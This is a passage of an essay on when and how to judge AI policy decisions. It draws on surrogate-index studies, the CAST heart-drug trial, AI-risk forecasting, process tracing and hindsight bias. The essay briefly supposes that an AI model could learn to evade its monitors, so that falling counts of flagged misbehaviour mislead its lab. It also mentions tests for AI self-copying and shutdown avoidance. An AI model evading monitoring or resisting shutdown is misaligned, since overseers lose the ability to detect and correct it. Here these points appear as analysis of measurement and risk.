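Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside County had followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that GAIN raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using that result, Athey and colleagues built the index from 13,725 people at three other sites and applied it to the first six quarters of Riverside data.

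With six quarters of data, the index predicted 6.1 points. Someone who assumed that the average effect over those quarters would last would have predicted 11.7, which is higher because the early gains later shrank. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1, which was much too low.

The result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The nine-year average includes the six early quarters used to predict it. GAIN's effect also faded without changing sign, so the test shows that an index can predict fading but doesn't show whether it can predict a reversal.

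Whether the predicted effect is positive or negative also depends on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Athey and colleagues checked comparability against the full data and found that it did not hold, though the mismatch was only about one point.

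*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test at Netflix, covering 1,098 variants of its recommendation system. It examined whether a surrogate index based on 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusions as 63 days of data. The conclusions agreed about 95 percent of the time, but always answering "no clear effect" would have matched the 63-day result in about four fifths of cases. Using the index would never have led Netflix to adopt a change that the 63-day data showed to be clearly harmful, but it would have missed 35 percent of the changes that the 63-day data supported.

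Netflix can accept those misses because shorter tests let it run more experiments. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53 percent more would make up for the loss. A government that wrongly abandons a good AI policy can't make up for the mistake by trying many others.

The index has done less well over longer periods. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared it with the actual results of nine long trials in developing countries and found that it underestimated the benefits by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. This was probably partly because the early measurements missed some of the ways in which the programmes helped. The average adult effect of the childhood programmes that Hart and colleagues gathered was only +0.04, so an error of that size could make a typical benefit look like a harm.

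### A steadier heartbeat and more deaths

A surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to expect that drugs which suppress the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s.

Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. These patients then received an active drug or a placebo at random. The *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo (3.0 percent). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

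An index built on extra heartbeats alone would have predicted fewer deaths. The surrogacy assumption failed because the drugs also killed people in some way that the researchers didn't understand and a count of extra beats didn't capture. CAST is not an example of a sign reversal, because the good early results were for extra heartbeats, not deaths. The drugs may have increased deaths from the start.

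Later doctors may have made the opposite mistake. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the verdict to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not included. People could just as easily extend a verdict on one AI lab or one generation of models to others that aren't comparable.

If an AI lab's model has learned to evade its monitors, a falling count of flagged misbehaviour could mislead the lab, much as the count of extra heartbeats misled doctors.

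### Why nobody can calibrate an index for AI catastrophe

To build a surrogate index, researchers need cases where they know both the early measurements and the final outcome. They have no such cases for AI catastrophe, because no AI system has caused one, and the worst kind would leave nobody to update the index. Engineers at internet companies face a much milder version of this problem. At a 2026 workshop, 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed that validating an index requires at least some long experiments (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating for the Long Term*).

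Gathering the missing evidence could itself be dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect ways of getting evidence about the risk typically require someone to build powerful AI, which increases the risk if it is real.

Comparability is also doubtful. The workshop's participants generally thought that an index works only for experiments of the same kind and goes out of date as the experiments change. One described how using an index can also spoil it. A company might find that users who are active after seven days are usually still active after sixty, and then send everyone a notification every seventh day. The early measurement would go up but no longer predict the later one. An AI company that knows which safety test outsiders care about most has a similar temptation to raise its score on that test.

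People therefore use early measures that they can't calibrate, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, the number of incidents, one country's lead over another in months, and forecasts. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out how much people could learn from such measures. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1 percent. The participants spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

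One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 percent, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. That is an average over the possible answers, and one answer could matter far more than another. In one of the institute's examples, a worried person at 25 percent would drop to 6.2 percent after one answer, which has a 20 percent chance, and rise to 29.7 percent otherwise. The estimate also predates relevant events, such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

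The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The worried participants gave a 40 percent chance that AI would do severe harm in that time, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. They differed mostly about timing. The worried group's median estimate for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger is therefore about the critical date, and evidence from the next few years may do little to settle it.

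Reporting a single probability can hide how little anyone knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. Someone judging an AI decision could likewise report how much of the evidence shows that it helped, and how much more is only consistent with that.

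### Judging a single decision

Without a sample or a calibrated index, someone judging a decision can still check whether a predicted effect is on track to occur. Suppose a government's AI safety institute has 50 evaluators who test new models by hand, and each finds about one serious fault a year. In January 2027, the institute assigns 30 of them to build an automated test suite over two years. It expects all 50 to be testing again from January 2029 and, with the suite's help, to find 80 faults a year.

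That benefit depends on five steps. The staff must finish the suite, and the suite must detect known faults, keep working on new kinds of model, and find faults that manual testing would have missed. The companies must then fix those faults. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of completing all five is 33 percent. After the first two, the chance rises to 51 percent, even though the suite hasn't yet prevented anything.

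Political scientists call this method process tracing. Stephen Van Evera, in a 1997 guide to research methods, distinguishes evidence that a claim needs from evidence that would nearly prove it. The institute's claim needs the suite to detect known faults. Failure to detect them would seriously weaken the claim, but success would support it only slightly. A company's repair log showing that the suite found a fault that manual testers had missed in their own examination would nearly prove the later steps. The lack of such a log would mean little, since companies often keep them secret.

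CAST also illustrates a weakness of tracing steps. Doctors could watch the drugs suppress extra heartbeats, and they had a sensible account of how that would save lives, but the drugs did harm through a different process that the doctors weren't tracking. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* says people usually cite the case to show that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. It also describes the dissent of a scholar named Holman, who thinks the case doesn't support that lesson because the drug industry's financial interests had distorted the evidence. Both readings should worry anyone who judges AI decisions, since there are no trials to consult and many of the accounts of how a decision helped come from the company that made it. It would help if a critic of each decision wrote out the steps by which it might do harm, and evaluators checked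 those as well.

The institute can put its expectations in a table before it starts. The measure is the total number of serious faults its evaluators find before release, and the baseline is the total they would find if all 50 evaluators stayed on manual testing.

| Review date | Effect so far if the suite works | Effect so far if it adds nothing | What should have happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
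| January 2028 | −30 | −30 | The suite detects most of the faults that staff found by hand in 2026 |
| January 2029 | −60 | −60 | It has found a serious fault that manual testers missed |
| January 2030 | −30 | −60 | Evaluators found about 80 faults in 2029 |
| January 2032 | +30 | −60 | The suite still works on models released in 2031 |
| January 2037 | +180 | −60 | Evaluators still find about 80 faults a year |

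At the first two reviews, the effect so far is the same whether or not the suite will ever work, so only the last column distinguishes the two cases.

A complete verdict in January 2030 might read: "So far, the decision has meant that evaluators found 30 fewer serious faults before release than they would have if all 50 had stayed on manual testing. If the suite keeps working, the decision will have increased the total number found once January 2031 has passed."

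The table also shows how confident the institute needs to be at the start. By January 2032 the expected effect is positive only if the suite has more than a 67 percent chance of working. By January 2037, 25 percent is enough.

The baseline also has to be updated, because the number of faults in new models will change. In the first two years, the 20 people still testing by hand give a rough idea of what 50 would have found. After that, the institute could pick a few models at random each year and have some of its staff test them without the suite. It would find slightly fewer faults, but it would still have a baseline to compare the suite with.

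Fixing the review dates in advance matters because results vary by chance. Suppose a project is useless but has a 20 percent chance of looking good at any one review. If its defenders can choose the best of five reviews, they have a 67 percent chance of finding one that looks good (somewhat less if one review's result affects the next). Critics who choose the worst review have the same advantage. But a fixed date shouldn't stop anyone from acting in an emergency. The CAST researchers were right not to wait for the planned end of their trial while patients were dying.

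### When "too early to tell" is a fair answer

As with development projects, a defender of a decision can always ask for more time before it is judged. Because this argument can be made for any decision at any date, it can't be evidence that a particular decision was right.

A request for more time deserves credit only if it comes with a mechanism, an expected date and an observation that would refute it. In January 2028 the institute's director could say that the suite will start finding new faults by January 2029, because by then it will cover the kinds of test that manual testers have no time for. If she also promises to close the project unless the suite finds some by then, her request is fair. If she says only that the project is changing the institute's culture and that the benefits will show in time, nobody could prove her wrong, and her statement gives no reason to wait.

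Suppose an observer thinks the suite has a 50 percent chance of working. A suite that will work has a 90 percent chance of passing the review in January 2028, and one that won't has a 30 percent chance. The observer should raise her estimate to 75 percent if the suite passes and lower it to 12.5 percent if it fails. Cancelling the project after a failed review would limit the loss to 30 faults instead of 60. A vague promise about culture is equally compatible with success and failure, so she should stay at 50 percent whatever happens.

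The director might have a good excuse for missing a review, such as a supplier going bankrupt. She can then propose a new date, but the missed review still counts against her, and others should be able to check her excuse. Several good excuses in a row are worse than one, even if each is true, because they suggest that she doesn't know how long such projects take.

Slow benefits also count for less when the critical date may be near. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that it arrives, there is only a 33 percent chance that it still lies ahead in January 2032, and an 11 percent chance in January 2037. The large gain in the last row of the table is then mostly a gain in worlds that are unlikely to exist. Someone who defends a decision by pointing to 2037 therefore owes an argument about AI timelines as well as one about the test suite. (If all that matters is how good the institute's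 testing is on the critical date, and not how many faults it has found in total, the suite already helps from January 2029.)

### Closing the case too soon

People can also end an evaluation at a date that suits them. Large internet companies have several examples of effects that reversed over time, although Sigerson and colleagues report that most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare. The exceptions included changes to the quality of what users see. Facebook removed several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A manager with a monthly growth target could have cited the one-month result as evidence that the filters were a mistake.

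YouTube made the opposite kind of change when it ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. In both cases low-quality material brought a quick gain and a slow loss, perhaps because people are slow to lose interest in a service that wastes their time. Someone who recognised that pattern in advance would have had good reason to wait, and could have said roughly how long.

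The people who choose when to judge a decision often have a stake in the verdict. A company can declare a safety programme a success on the day it announces the programme, and a politician can declare a law a failure before the regulator has hired anyone. Once either verdict is published, few people have a reason to reopen it. A list of later reviews makes it harder to stop at an early verdict, just as it makes it harder to defer one forever.

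### Knowing how it turned out

Waiting brings more evidence but makes it harder to be fair to the people who decided. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had ended. Different groups heard different endings. People tended to show hindsight bias, thinking that the ending they had heard had been likely all along, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. In another study, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. For events they thought had happened, people later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had.

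Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people judge the quality of a choice by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. In one of their cases, a surgeon operates on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 percent of patients die from the operation. People rated the decision to operate as better when they read that the man lived than when they read that he died, although the surgeon knew the same things in both versions.

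The result is sometimes relevant to judging a decision. If a judge doesn't know what the surgeon knew, a patient's death is some evidence that the surgeon overlooked something. Baron and Hershey gave their readers all the information the surgeon had, so those readers had no such reason to count the death against the surgeon. People judging AI decisions often do have that reason to consider the result, because companies seldom publish what their managers believed when they made a decision.

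Both biases can make a reversal in the results look like a change in the decision-maker's wisdom. In January 2029 the institute's director is down 60 faults, and critics will say that anyone could have seen it coming. In 2037 she may be up 180, and biographers will praise her foresight. Both groups will be judging the same choice, made with the same information. A memo from January 2027 giving her probabilities and reasons would let people check the criticism and the praise against what she expected at the time. The institute could also ask a panel that doesn't know the result to read the memo and judge the choice, while other people add up the effects. Such a panel would be impossible for a decision as famous as the release of ChatGPT, because everyone would know the result, but most decisions are obscure enough.

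### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think that removing bias would not solve the problem. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this. Many ordinary actions also affect which people are later born, and the people who take them cannot know what will follow either. Lenman concludes that people can foresee only a tiny part of an action's consequences. If he is right, judging an AI decision after eight years instead of two makes no difference, because nearly all its effects will still be to come.

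Hilary Greaves answered part of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). The bandit has no more reason to think that sparing the woman will lead to a tyrant than that killing her will. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out when he weighs his options, though not in reality. She calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it should stop anyone from acting on the effects they can foresee.

She is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, where people have real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to compare them. Her example is a charity that saves lives and may also change the size of the population, which could be good or bad in several ways. Chip export controls are probably another example, because there are specific reasons to expect them to help and specific reasons to expect them to backfire.

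One reply is that people should make their best guess at the probabilities anyway and act on the resulting expected effect. Critics think such guesses are arbitrary, and that someone whose guess gives +1 could as reasonably have made another that gives −1. They prefer to use a range of probabilities. In the invented example, the expected effect by January 2037 is 240p − 60, where p is the chance that the suite works. If the institute can say only that p is between 20 and 80 percent, the expected effect is between −12 and +132, so it could be negative or positive. Evidence can reduce this kind of cluelessness. If a successful first review raises the bottom of the range to 30 percent, the lowest expected effect becomes +12, and the whole range is positive.

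Another reply is that many effects fade, as the gains from most preschool programmes do, so the distant future matters less than Lenman suggests. That works for some decisions, but not for those that affect who is born or whether humanity survives. Extinction is permanent, so if a decision prevents it, later events can't undo the fact that people lived who otherwise wouldn't have, though those events could still make the future bad.

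None of these replies shows that anyone can know all of a decision's future effects, but a verdict with a date doesn't require that knowledge. "Thirty fewer faults found by January 2030" is true or false whatever happens in 2300. Someone who uses it as a reason to build another test suite is also assuming that harms after 2030 won't outweigh the benefit, and that assumption needs its own defence.
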